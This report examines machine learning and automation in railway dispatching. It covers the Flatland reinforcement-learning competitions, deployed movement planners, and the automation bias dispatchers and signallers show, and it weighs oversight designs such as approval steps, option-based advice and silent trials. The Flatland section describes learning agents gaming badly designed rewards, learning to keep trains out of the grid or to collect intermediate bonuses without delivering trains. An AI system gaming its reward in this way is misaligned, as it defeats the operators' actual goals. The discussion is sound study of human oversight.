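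Machine learning can speed up the solver without replacing it. ADA-PMB uses a learned model to suggest speed profiles for some trains, and the solver can ignore these suggestions. Haque, Sehmisch and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Enhanced Reduce-Repair-Refine-Optimize Framework for Real-Time Train Platforming*, use learning to narrow the choice of routes at disrupted stations before an optimiser chooses among them. Within 60 seconds, their method equalled or beat a recent heuristic in more than 80% of cases and did worse in the rest. They found that narrowing works best when the optimiser can restore routes the model excluded. Using learning this way seems sensible, because a bad suggestion wastes time but can't make the solver break its constraints.

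### Reinforcement learning in Flatland

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Training takes a long time, but the trained program can then choose actions very quickly. *Review on Electric Railway System Optimization* (2026) rates several such methods for rescheduling as needing little computation, fast enough for real-time use and moderately robust. It rates an optimisation method for lines shared by passenger and freight trains as needing a lot of computation, too slow for real-time use and low in robustness.

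The Flatland competitions compared the two approaches more directly. Flatland is a simplified railway on a grid, developed by the Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) and the competition platform AIcrowd. In the 2020 competition, trains moved one cell at a time, broke down at random and couldn't reverse, so two trains that met head-on were stuck for good. Laurent, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *Flatland Competition 2020*, report these results:

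| Team | Method | Trains that reached their destination | Environments attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| An_Old_Driver | Optimisation heuristics | 98.6% | 363 |
| JBR_HSE | Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 336 |
| Netcetera | Reinforcement learning | 88.1% | 229 |
| MARMot-Lab-NUS | Reinforcement learning | 66.4% | 230 |

JBR_HSE had a lower percentage than Netcetera but ranked above it because it got through many more environments, which became progressively harder. The winner had the highest percentage even though it attempted the most environments, so its result is clearer. Its program planned one train at a time, each avoiding the trains already planned, then repeatedly replanned small groups of trains to shorten the total travel time. When a train broke down, it replanned the trains that would have followed it over the same switches and crossings.

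The competition also showed how a badly chosen reward can teach the wrong behaviour. If the penalties were too strict, trains could learn never to enter the grid. In a simplified version of JBR_HSE's reward, a train gets 10 points for arriving and loses 5 for a deadlock. A train that enters then gains points on average if the chance of deadlock is below two thirds. If the penalty were 50 points, the chance would have to be below one in six. Early in training, a train probably gets stuck more often than that, so it would learn to stay out. The programs could also learn to collect bonuses for intermediate goals without getting their trains to their destinations.

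*Flatland-RL* (2020), a paper on the simulator, reports that SBB successfully adapted some of the best methods from the 2019 competition to its own scheduling data. The paper also concludes that reinforcement learning needed more research before it could be a solid alternative to optimisation. The 2020 competition was easier than real dispatching in important ways. All trains moved at the same speed, and when a train broke down, the program was told exactly how long the breakdown would last.

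A newer comparison, *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026), tests a reinforcement-learning system called Maze-Flatland against four others, including the method that won in 2020. Maze-Flatland left an average of no more than four trains (at most 5%) in deadlock per run. But it cancelled more trains under extreme load, and its delays grew as traffic increased. The paper calls this the best trade-off, which is true if avoiding deadlock matters more than avoiding cancellations and delays.

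Language models seem further from being used for scheduling and dispatching. A brief search of research preprints found no language-model agent that reschedules trains. The closest railway example was *A Driver Advisory System Based on Large Language Model for High-speed Train* (Luo, Xun and Wang, 2025), which tested in simulation a system that advises drivers on handling faults. *MAFIG* (2026), which concerns emergencies in scheduling systems such as those at ports and warehouses, notes that larger models generally make better decisions but respond more slowly. A language model's recommendations for trains would also need checking against every constraint, which optimisers already do.

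### Results from working railways

Dispatchers still reschedule trains manually in most of the world. Knutsen and colleagues know of exceptions only at two large US freight railways, Norfolk Southern and Union Pacific, and on parts of some lines in Switzerland.

Norfolk Southern has the most specific results. In June, Norfolk Southern and GE (2010) announced that GE's Movement Planner could increase average train speed by 10–20%, or 2 to 4 mph, and that each extra mile per hour could save about $200 million a year. Every division of the railway was using the software by March 2015. Norfolk Southern's *Advanced Technologies for Improved Service* reports a gain of 10%, or about 2 mph, in divisions that had used it for more than a year. This is a real improvement if the software caused it, but it is at the bottom of the predicted range.

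INFORMS's *2017 Edelman Finalist GE and Norfolk Southern*, a summary of the companies' entry for an operations research award, gives savings of more than $400 million a year. Multiplying 2 mph by $200 million produces the same figure, so the savings may not have been measured separately. Average speed also depends on traffic, weather and track work. Comparing divisions with and without the software over the same months would give much better evidence, and the gradual rollout from 2010 made this comparison possible.

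Union Pacific's system is larger. According to Mannino, whose research group helped to develop it, about 1,000 trains are running on the network at any time, and the software was in use in all 12 regions by autumn 2021. To manage a network this size, it first plans the movements between complicated areas, then checks whether each area can handle the planned arrivals. If one can't, it adds a constraint and plans again. *OptRail’s Advanced Movement Planner successfully in operation* (2021), a joint announcement by Union Pacific and the supplier, credits the system with improving safety, efficiency and productivity but gives no measured results.

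There is less public evidence from Europe. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes SBB's Rail Control System as providing live traffic monitoring and routing options, but gives no figures for its effect on delays. ADA-PMB was running in six parts of Germany in 2025, each with 500 to 2,200 train journeys a day. Zieger and Richta write that it is already having an effect in service and has received both praise and criticism, but they don't report any change in punctuality.

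DB InfraGO could measure how the recommendations affect delays by turning them on and off on randomly chosen days. Comparing delays after dispatchers followed the advice with delays after they didn't would be misleading. Staff are less likely to carry out recommendations when conflicts are piling up, and delays are worse at those times anyway, so even useless advice would appear to reduce delays.

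## Do dispatchers rely too much on automated advice?

Dispatchers in the German pilot don't use some of their software's recommendations when they are busiest. Dispatchers could also rely on such software too much, by following it when it is wrong or no longer looking for problems it doesn't report. The harm would depend on what information dispatchers have that the software lacks.

### Listening to the railway

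*Understanding How Train Dispatchers Manage and Control Trains* (Roth, Malsch and Multer, 2001), a study for the US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), gives the most detailed account of a dispatcher's job. The researchers sat beside dispatchers at two US centres, one mostly for passenger trains and one mostly for freight, and interviewed experienced staff at the passenger centre. The fieldwork was small and dates from 1998, but it shows what dispatchers do.

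Dispatching would be fairly routine without late trains, unscheduled trains and maintenance crews who want time on the track. To decide where two trains should pass, a dispatcher has to predict when each will arrive, sometimes while a train is still in another dispatcher's area. Arrival times depend on the type of train, the weather and the condition of the track.

Dispatchers got much of the information for these predictions by overhearing radio conversations meant for somebody else. Roth, Malsch and colleagues give several examples in *Understanding How Railroad Dispatchers Manage and Control Trains*, a shorter paper on the same study. When a conductor told the driver that the train could leave New London, the dispatcher checked the time against the timetable to see how late the train was. When a driver discussed an engine fault with the mechanical department, the dispatcher learned early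 that the train would need another locomotive.

Dispatchers also caught dangerous mistakes by listening. One overheard a flagman tell the track crew he was protecting that they could come out at a place called Endels. The dispatcher had blocked a track for them, but Endels was on the far side of a different track that was still open to trains. He set signals to stop the oncoming trains and called the flagman. The interlocking couldn't have prevented an accident here, because it had no information about the crew.

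Scheduling software can take over much of the forecasting, and may do it better. The dispatchers in the study thought more accurate train locations would help them, and the report recommends a real-time planning aid. But a dispatcher listens to the radio partly to learn what is coming. If a program supplies the forecast, she has less reason to listen and might miss the flagman's mistake, which is unrelated to the forecast.

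Roth and colleagues saw a similar risk in replacing radio calls with digital messages, because others can't overhear a private message. The radio was already overloaded, and they didn't conclude that railways should keep everything on it. They thought dispatchers eavesdropped because their displays showed so little. The information dispatchers overheard is a useful list of what a new system needs to provide.

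### How reliance goes wrong

Automation bias can lead a dispatcher to make two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong prompt despite evidence against it. For example, she might follow a program's recommendation to hold a local train for an express, even though she has just heard on the radio that the express has engine trouble. An error of omission is missing a problem because the program didn't flag it, such as a conflict between trains that is visible on her screen.

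Researchers disagree about why people rely too much on automated advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes two explanations. In one, people use the advice as a shortcut because checking takes effort. In the other, they check too little because they believe the machine is better than it is. The paper cites an experiment that found only a fairly weak link between believing computers are superior and making errors of commission (following wrong advice), which favours the first explanation. It also cites a review that found more bias when a system recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis. If that applies to railways, the message "hold the local" is riskier than a graph showing where the two trains will meet.

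The term applies only when the person could have known better. The East Palestine analyst never saw the alert from Salem because they were too busy with more urgent ones, not because they trusted the equipment too much.

Complacency is a gradual decline in monitoring. After the program has been right for months, the dispatcher checks its decisions less often, and on most days nothing goes wrong as a result. Boredom also weakens monitoring over a shift that lasts many hours. In *Automation in railway control*, Bickell reports a review by engineers at the consultancy Lloyd's Register Rail, who put the limit of attention for passive monitoring at about half an hour.

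Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. Its loss shows up when the program stops or reaches a problem it can't solve. A dispatcher who has been setting every route already knows these things, but one who has been watching may first need to find out where the trains are. A dispatcher can also lose skill, though more slowly. She may know exactly where every train is but not have practised replanning a junction for a year.

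The opposite error is to ignore a system because it has often been wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes avoid it even when it outperforms them. The Singapore controller made this error with a fixed-limit detector, after learning to treat alarms for unidentified trains as false.

A poorly understood system can cause people to stop believing its warnings. In 2013, a train killed a cyclist at a crossing near Witham, in eastern England, where the warning lights were correctly red. Bickell describes the official investigation, which found that some users had lost patience with the long red periods and relied on their own judgement. The red periods were longer because the control system had been treating trains due to stop at Witham as non-stopping, and signallers didn't know that this setting affected the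 crossing. These users were members of the public, but maintenance staff who receive too many warnings have the same reason to disregard them.

A system can have a high reliability figure even when most of the warnings staff receive are false. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) cites a review of experiments in which automation that was less than 70% reliable was worse than no automation. The point machine model in the earlier example is well above 70% reliable, yet 92% of its warnings are false.

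### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic argument about automation and skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Her paper is mainly about industrial plants and presents an argument rather than an experiment.

Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These are mostly monitoring the system and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both. Skills fade without use, so formerly expert operators may be out of practice when they have to take over. They are also likely to take over when something is wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual.

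Taking over also requires knowing the current state of the process. An operator who controls the process by hand learns this as she works, but one who has been watching has to work it out after the alarm, when time is short.

If designers chose a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person monitoring it can't properly check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training.

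*Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025), a review of control-room research, still cites her warning that automation can leave operators dependent and poorly prepared for failures. Her argument applies less strongly to trains than to aircraft. Bickell compares railway automation with the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, after its autopilot disengaged and the crew couldn't make sense of their instruments. But he points out that with automatic driving in London, wrong decisions by the driver or signaller would at worst bring the service to a standstill. Dispatchers can usually stop the trains while they work out what is happening, which increases delays but gives them time that pilots lack.

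### British signallers and automatic route setting

The best evidence from railways comes from a group at the University of Nottingham that studied Automatic Route Setting (ARS), a system used in British signalling centres since the late 1980s. ARS uses the timetable to set a route for each train and decides which goes first when trains are late. It follows rules that engineers wrote and doesn't learn from data. It acts by itself unless the signaller steps in, so it isn't strictly decision support. The signaller gets no notice of which route it will set next.

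Balfe and colleagues watched signallers at eight workstations in four centres. They made 24 observations of 90 minutes each, all in the late afternoon, and noted every five seconds what the signaller was doing. The 21 men who took part had at least five years' experience with ARS.

| Activity | Average share of time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the screens | 48% | 16–73% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% |
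| Planning | 11% | 3–23% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0–21% |
| Not involved in signalling | 22% | 4–66% |

More than half of the monitoring was passive, meaning that the signaller was sitting back. Signallers must still have been taking in some of what was on the screens, because they often intervened straight after a passive spell, and nobody left his workstation for as long as three minutes. They were therefore not necessarily complacent, even when 66% of a 90-minute period went on other things, such as talking or reading a newspaper. The researchers suggest that passive monitoring is a sensible way to save effort when little is happening.

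At the end, each signaller rated 19 statements about ARS. Those who intervened least were more likely to agree that they trusted it, could rely on it and understood how it worked. Those who spent the most time on other things were more likely to trust a routing decision they were unsure about. But the amount of monitoring had no detectable link with trust, which doesn't fit the simple theory that people who trust a machine stop watching it.

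The low-intervention group had only eight signallers and the high-intervention group only five. Comparing answers to 19 statements for three activities takes 57 tests, of which about three would look significant by chance. The researchers found nine significant differences, so some are probably real, but any one of them alone is weak evidence. The direction of cause is also unclear. Signallers who understand ARS may intervene less because they know when it will work correctly, or those who rarely intervene may not have found out where it goes wrong.

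*Impact of Automation*, by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, reports a separate experiment with six signallers from a London signal box in a training simulator. Each worked for half an hour at three levels of automation: setting every route by hand, using automatic routes along fixed paths, and using ARS. After 15 minutes, the researchers announced that a platform at a busy station had closed. The signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes.

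| | By hand | Fixed paths | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average workload before the closure | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Average workload after the closure | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Performance against the timetable | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Passive monitoring in each 15 minutes | 22 seconds | 236 seconds | 365 seconds |

Workload rose most steeply after the closure for signallers using ARS, because they suddenly had to route trains around the platform themselves. Bainbridge's argument predicts this. Their workload still stayed lower than in the other conditions, and ARS gave the best and most consistent results overall. The difference between ARS and the much simpler fixed paths was too small to establish with six participants, and two signallers did better with the fixed paths.

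The simulator scored performance only over the whole half hour, so the experiment can't show whether ARS helped or hindered during the disruption. Somebody also told the signallers about the closure, which made the test easier because they didn't have to notice that anything was wrong. The researchers didn't measure situation awareness, mainly because there was no validated way to do so for signallers.

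Interviews gave a less favourable picture of ARS. Balfe (2010) found in *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems* that ARS performs poorly during disruption, partly because of poor programming and planning data, and that its lack of feedback makes it hard to predict. An interview study that Balfe and colleagues summarise found that signallers' physical work had fallen but their mental work may have risen, because they now also had to anticipate what ARS would do.

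Signallers have found their own ways to manage this, such as placing electronic reminders on signals. A reminder is a safety device that prevents any route from being set past the signal. In the simulator, signallers used reminders far more with ARS than without it, and earlier research had found them using reminders to stop ARS from making bad decisions even when safety was not at risk. Signallers who do this are hardly following ARS blindly. After decades of working with it, British signallers seem to know its weaknesses quite well.

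None of this measures over-reliance directly, which would require knowing when ARS made a mistake and how often the signaller failed to correct it. The observations recorded how often signallers intervened but not whether they were right to, and the experiment didn't include a hidden error. In an aviation simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down an engine that wasn't on fire. Three quarters of them did so, although other instruments contradicted the advice, compared with a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist. This suggests that experts can follow bad advice in an emergency, but the 75% figure shouldn't be applied to dispatchers, who do a different job and have different ways to check.

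### Dispatchers and learned models

A brief search found no study that measures how often dispatchers follow wrong advice from a learned model or overlook a problem because the model didn't report it. It also found no control-room experiment from 2025 or 2026 with dispatchers or signallers. The search wasn't exhaustive, but Mancuso and colleagues came to a similar view after searching four databases in May 2025 for studies of how operators work with AI-based decision support in control rooms. Of the 25 recent papers they examined closely, only two were about railways. Twelve dealt with trust, but few measured it rigorously, usually relying on questionnaires and interviews. Those methods record what operators think of a system, which may be very different from how they behave when it is wrong.

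The ARS results may not apply to learned models. In the observations, signallers' trust in ARS was linked most clearly with how well they understood it, ahead of its reliability, which is the most important factor in laboratory studies. Signallers can learn how ARS behaves because its rules rarely change. A model that engineers retrain every few months may behave differently each time, so a dispatcher's experience with last year's version could mislead her about the current one.

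Over-reliance may also take time to appear. In the German pilot, carrying out a recommendation still takes so many manual steps that accepting bad advice saves little effort. When accepting a recommendation takes one click, staff may follow both good and bad advice more often.

### What over-reliance does to a second check

Railways often justify a model by pointing out that a person also checks. The value of this check depends on what the person finds among the cases that the model missed:

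P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(human misses, given that the model missed).

Suppose a model misses 10% of developing faults and an inspector working without it misses 20%. If their misses are independent, 2% of faults are missed by both. Out of 1,000 faults, the model misses 100 and the inspector finds 80 of those, leaving 20 undetected.

Now suppose the inspector sees the model's output and doesn't look closely when it reports no fault, so she overlooks 80% of the faults the model missed. Together they now miss 80 faults out of 1,000, four times as many as before, even though each performs the same as before when tested alone.

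The inspector and model together miss 8% of faults, which is still better than the 20% the inspector would miss alone. With the same degree of over-reliance, the pair would do worse than the inspector alone only if the model missed more than 25% of faults. A good model can therefore make the railway safer even when staff trust it too much. The danger is in assuming that the pair misses only 2% and, for instance, inspecting less often as a result.

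The formula also assumes that someone acts on every correct warning. If staff ignore some of them, the total is

P(nobody acts) = P(both miss) + P(model warns) × P(human ignores the warning).

With invented figures again, the two kinds of error compare as follows:

| Faults the human overlooks after a model miss | Correct warnings the human ignores | Faults nobody acts on |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 2% |
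| 80% | none | 8% |
| 20% | 10% | 11% |
| 80% | 10% | 17% |

Ignoring one correct warning in ten does more harm here than relying heavily on the model when it gives no warning, because the model detects far more faults than it misses. A campaign to make staff more sceptical could backfire if it also made them trust correct warnings less.

If inspectors miss many of the same faults as the model, that doesn't prove they rely on it too much, because some faults are hard for both to detect. A hairline crack may escape both the model and an inspector who has never seen its results. To separate the two causes, a railway would have to give comparable cases to inspectors with and without the model's results. If both groups overlook 80% of the faults the model missed, those faults are hard to detect, and hiding the results won't help.

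For dispatchers, the corresponding miss is a conflict that the software fails to predict. Because of the interlocking, most of these misses cause only delay. The human check matters most for safety where neither the software nor the interlocking has any data, as with the crew at Endels. In those cases it depends on the dispatcher continuing to listen.

### When is it right to defer?

A dispatcher may follow a program against her own judgement without making a mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow a prompt without looking at readily available evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which they know of the evidence and follow the prompt anyway. They regard the weak form as something like negligence. In the strong form, they argue, the operator defers to the program as an authority. This interferes with her autonomy, since she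 is no longer really making the decision, and with her duty to use human judgement when the stakes are high.

It is often rational for a dispatcher to defer to a more accurate program. Suppose a junction has two possible train orders. The program picks the better one 80% of the time and the dispatcher 65% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The program is right and the dispatcher wrong in 0.80 × 0.35 = 28% of all cases, and the reverse happens in 0.20 × 0.65 = 13%. The program is therefore right in 28 of every 41 disagreements, or about 68%. A dispatcher who always followed her own judgement would be wrong in more than twice as many disagreements as she was right.

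This objection is partly right, but the 68% is an average over all disagreements. If the dispatcher has heard that the express has engine trouble and the program lacks that information, the program might be right in only 20% of such cases, and she should overrule it however good its general record. Deference is rational when she has no relevant information that the program lacks, and much less so when she does. Balfe and colleagues describe this as calibrating trust to what the automation can do in the circumstances, and British signallers appear to do something like it when they take over from ARS during disruption.

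The two sides may be closer than they look. Jovchevski and colleagues object to trust that is "excessive and unwarranted", which leaves room for trust that a system has earned. The disagreement is over whether a dispatcher still has a duty to judge for herself when her own judgment would produce worse results. That duty is hard to defend for the order of trains at a junction, where a mistake delays trains by minutes. The case for it is much stronger when she serves as the second check. An inspector who always defers to the model catches nothing the model missed, so in the example the pair misses 10%, the same as the model alone. Each decision to defer might be reasonable, but together they remove the check the railway is paying for.

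Dispatchers also have less reason to rely on the absence of a warning than on a recommendation. A program that recommends sending the express first has at least compared the two orders in which the trains could run, but it may show no warning about a track crew only because it has no information about track crews.

### Chat assistants for engineers

Jovchevski and colleagues include chatbots among the systems that people now rely on for guidance and procedures, and SMRT's Jarvis offers railway engineers a chatbot. The search found no rail study of over-reliance on such chatbots, so any comparison with dispatchers is an inference.

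Errors of commission seem possible in the same way. If an engineer asks which point machine is causing a recurring fault and the assistant names the wrong one, its answer may be worded as confidently as a correct one. The engineer is usually in a better position than a dispatcher, because she can inspect the machine and find nothing wrong with it. The mistake wastes part of a three-hour night shift but doesn't put a defective part into service.

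An incomplete answer is harder to catch. Suppose a dispatcher asks whether an axle has ever overheated, and the assistant finds nothing because a workshop logged the earlier case against the wrong serial number. She sees an apparent all-clear, with nothing to make her suspicious. If she searched the records by hand, she might miss the same entry, but she would know which records she had searched. If she relies on the answer and returns the axle to service, the mistake could be as serious as a missed alarm.

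## What oversight arrangements have been proposed?

Most proposals for human oversight change what the operator sees, when she has to decide, or what her employer allows her to do. Researchers have tested very few of them on a railway, so much of the evidence comes from medicine, aviation and public administration.

### The case for and against a human check

People can use information that a model lacks, such as the flagman's mistake that the dispatcher overheard. They can also recognise situations that are not in the model's data. If a grass fire beside the track makes every bearing look hot, a controller who sees the smoke on a camera will understand the readings at once. Leach, head of human factors at Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), says in *Making sure artificial intelligence works in harmony with people* that people are good at adapting, spotting hazards and seeing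 when a situation is going wrong.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that in high-stakes cases, an operator must be able to justify her decision by the facts in front of her. If those facts contradicted the system's output, she can't justify following it just by saying that the system is usually right.

One argument against relying on human oversight is that most of the work of overseeing a reliable system is repetitive or requires watching closely for long periods, and Leach lists both among the things people do badly. People also miss defects when they are looking for them, as Toronto's inspectors did with the missing screws.

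A human check can make matters worse by giving people false confidence in a weak system. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they expect staff to catch its errors. One of its examples is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe cancer treatments in some cases. The providers relied on doctors to notice, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the program.

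These arguments apply to different kinds of check. A person adds a lot when she has her own source of information and time to use it, but very little when she spends ten seconds looking at the data the model used.

### Approval before action, or power to intervene

Under an approval arrangement, a person must agree before anything happens, as with the dispatching assistant in the German pilot. Automatic Route Setting (ARS) in Britain works under supervision, meaning that it acts by itself and a person can step in. Mussi and colleagues describe a more distant form of supervision for rescheduling, in which software decides and acts while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as train priorities.

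Approval is meant to stop a bad decision before it takes effect, so the approver needs enough time to judge it. For power grids, Mussi and colleagues define a "Last Time To Decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to work. Suppose a train with a suspect bearing will reach a viaduct in 12 minutes, and it takes 4 minutes to contact the driver and stop the train. The controller has 8 minutes to decide. If a check takes 5 minutes, she can complete it unless she is busy with something else for the first 4.

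The designers also have to choose what happens if nobody responds. For a suggestion to swap two trains, the sensible default is to keep the current plan. For a dangerously hot bearing, it is probably to hold the train at the next station and require a person's approval before it moves again. But false alarms would then stop trains automatically, and a train stopped in a tunnel can itself be a hazard.

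Supervision saves people from approving hundreds of routine decisions, but it depends on them staying alert. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. EDPS notes that investigators also blamed Uber's design, which did too little to make sure she was paying attention.

British signallers seem to supervise ARS much better than that, though its mistakes mostly cause delay. Balfe found that poor feedback from ARS and limited control over it hinder signallers, and recommended improving the feedback and letting them direct the system. A signaller could then tell ARS to hold a train, instead of stopping the train by placing a safety reminder on the signal.

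The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) doubts that a system requiring human approval is as different from a fully automated one as it appears. It says that if operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it acted alone. For a railway, this would mean that safety calculations should not assume the approver catches any errors until tests show which ones she catches.

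A second approver can help, particularly if both people judge the case separately. The EDPS calls this the parallel form of the "four-eyes principle". In the sequential form, the second person reviews the first person's decision and may be influenced by it. Neither form would have helped much at Elliston, because everyone involved already knew that the bearing was hot.

### Several options instead of one recommendation

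A program that says "hold the local" gives the dispatcher something to accept or reject. Under an approach called evaluative AI, the program shows several options with the evidence for and against each. For the junction described earlier, where a local train and an express compete for the same track, it might show this:

| | Delay if the express arrives at 10:02 | Delay if it arrives at 10:05 |
|---|---|---|
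| Local first | 1,200 passenger-minutes | none |
| Express first | 400 passenger-minutes | 700 passenger-minutes |

A dispatcher who has heard that the express has engine trouble can see that her information changes the answer. If the system gave only a single recommendation, she would have to work this out herself.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a working example called GridOptions, used in the control room of an electricity transmission company. It offers engineers a varied set of plans for preventing overloaded power lines up to 24 hours ahead, and compares how secure and how complicated each plan is. The researchers write that this approach reduces over-reliance and under-reliance, but they report no measurement of either.

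The idea has some indirect support in the finding that people are more easily misled by a specific recommendation than by help with the analysis. But all the options come from the same model, so a wrong train position makes every option unreliable. A dispatcher with two minutes to act may also lack the time to compare five plans, whereas GridOptions users often have hours.

Leach suggests that assistants should attach a confidence rating to each option. This would help only if the ratings were accurate, and GridOptions doesn't yet measure its uncertainty. Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose letting operators enter a plan of their own and compare it with the program's, which may be more useful. The dispatcher could then test an idea that the software hadn't offered, provided the software's model can represent it.

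### Prompts that make the operator reason

Jovchevski and colleagues propose adding "epistemic friction", features that make people stop and think before they accept advice. One is a reflection machine, a program that asks the user questions instead of giving answers. In medicine, it might ask a doctor why the system suggested a diagnosis and what else could explain the symptoms. A railway version might ask a dispatcher what could make an express train later than forecast.

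The other is a defeater, a built-in signal that an output may be wrong. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data, for example by showing that a detector is overdue for calibration. A rebutting defeater presents evidence for a different conclusion. If the model diagnoses a failing bearing, a rebutting defeater might show that the bearing at the other end of the axle is equally hot, which could mean a dragging brake.

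Both address errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice. They help less with errors of omission, because there is no output to question when the system gives no warning. The EDPS describes "awareness checkpoints", which could partly fill this gap. These are short tasks at intervals, such as a question about the current situation or a simulated anomaly.

Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that neither tool suits decisions people must make within seconds, that operators may learn to click through the questions, and that too many defeaters could overload them. If every recommendation triggers a 30-second prompt, a dispatcher who gets 40 recommendations an hour will spend 20 minutes of each hour answering prompts. It would be better to reserve prompts for cases where the evidence conflicts or a mistake would have serious consequences.

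Another objection is that the reflection machine may itself be biased. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that people have less reason to defer to it because it doesn't state facts. This reply is only partly convincing, since questions can also mislead. For example, a dispatcher who must answer three questions about an express has less attention left for the track crew.

The evidence for these tools is mostly suggestive, but experiments have tested two simpler remedies. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which people made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Making them accountable for a different part of the task didn't help.

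Explanations have a worse record. In an experiment that EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with help from a model. When the model's recommendation was wrong and came with a simple explanation, their choices became significantly less accurate. Other studies have found that explanations reduce over-reliance, particularly on difficult tasks. The Porto metro software's explanations could help a technician find a leak, but they could also make a false alarm more persuasive.

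### AI4REALNET and joint decisions

AI4REALNET is a research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, with funding from the European Union and Switzerland. The Swiss and German railways take part. According to the AI-on-Demand Platform, it runs from October 2023 to March 2027. The framework that Leyli-abadi and colleagues developed for it has three modes of control:

- **Full human control with AI assistance.** The software gathers information and may suggest good options, but the operator carries out every action.
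- **Joint decision-making.** The operator and the software both monitor the network, decide and act, so each needs to know what the other is doing.
- **Full AI control.** The software performs simple tasks from start to finish, and the operator decides how to combine them. If something fails, control returns to a level at which she can intervene in detail.

The framework also lists four ways for software to support the operator's thinking. Transparency means explaining the software's output, and exploration means letting her try out ideas. Animation means asking her to reflect or contribute, much as a reflection machine does. Mirroring means showing the operator her own habits, such as a tendency to favour express trains.

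These features are meant to prevent loss of skill and interest as well as bad decisions, but whether they do is still unknown. AI4REALNET has a plan for collecting evidence. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, reports that the project has defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, with procedures for assessing workload and trust. Mussi and colleagues admit that real examples of people and AI learning from each other are still limited. Leyli-abadi and colleagues compared GridOptions with their own framework and found that GridOptions offers only the first mode and doesn't directly support learning, trust or motivation.

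The third mode has the problem that Bainbridge described, because an operator who normally combines ready-made tasks may not have the skill to take over in detail. Joint learning has a different weakness, which is that software that learns from the dispatcher's decisions may also learn her mistakes and become less able to catch them. Its behaviour will also keep changing, which makes it harder for her to learn when to trust it.

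### RSSB's seven principles

The most specific railway guidance comes from RSSB. Leach, McCulloch and Arnes (2025), in *Human factors principles for the design and operation of artificial intelligence (AI)*, set out seven principles. In this table, the examples for a desk that handles bearing alarms are illustrations and don't come from RSSB:

| Principle | What it asks for | Possible use at a bearing-alarm desk |
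|---|---|---|
| User empowerment | Work divided to suit human strengths and limits | Software collects past readings, and an analyst decides |
| Ongoing capability development | Staff who stay competent as the AI changes | Analysts regularly assess alarms without the model |
| Collaborative human-AI teamwork | People and AI working as an integrated team | The screen shows who or what is handling each alarm |
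| Transparency and explainability | Output that users can understand and question | The model shows which readings are missing |
| Calibrated trust | Neither too much reliance nor too little | Analysts see how many recent warnings were right |
| Ethical awareness | Respect for social norms, and attention to bias | Passengers on older trains get equal protection |
| Proactive organisational readiness | Preparation before the AI arrives | The railway trains extra analysts in advance |

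RSSB drafted its seven principles after reviewing 187 papers, mainly on cars, healthcare and aviation, where AI is more established, and then refined them in interviews with experts. The principles cover most of the failures described so far. But they don't limit how many alarms one person handles or how often a model may be wrong, so a railway could claim to follow all seven even if its only analyst was overworked.

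RSSB has published a fictional example in the slides *Optimising human/AI performance by integrating human factors into the design and operation* (Leach). A safety officer, Anna, notices that a camera system keeps flagging people in hoodies as high-risk. She reports it, an investigation finds the cause, and engineers correct the system. According to the slides, the next step is to apply the principles to real railway cases.

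Anna's case is also easy because she can see whom the system flags and so can notice a pattern in its false alarms. She would find it much harder to notice that it was missing trespassers in dark coats, because it would not show them to her.

### Trial running beside existing practice

In trial running, a model receives live data and logs its warnings, while staff carry on as before. Engineers later compare the log with what happened. Because nobody acts on the warnings, they don't prevent the failures that engineers need to see to judge whether the warnings were right. A trial can reveal bad data, changed conditions and a badly chosen warning threshold before anyone depends on the model.

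The required length of the trial depends on how often the equipment fails. A model that catches 90% of failures would catch 29 in a row only about 5% of the time, so a run of 29 without a miss is good evidence that a model catches more than 90%. In the earlier example of a network with 10 point machine failures a week, this would take about three weeks, though the trial should also include a winter. Overheated bearings cause so few accidents that 29 would take about 20 months to occur across the whole United States, so a railway would also have to count defective bearings found in workshops.

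During a silent trial, the maintenance team does not see the model's warnings, even strong ones. If a strong warning concerns a point machine, the railway can reasonably wait to see whether the machine fails. If it concerns a bearing or rail, where a failure could be dangerous, an engineer outside the normal maintenance team should see the warning and have the part checked, even though this spoils one data point in the trial.

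A silent trial also tests only the model. Staff behave differently once they can see its output, so a second stage is needed in which they see the output while all existing inspections continue. A railway would have grounds to inspect less only after that stage.

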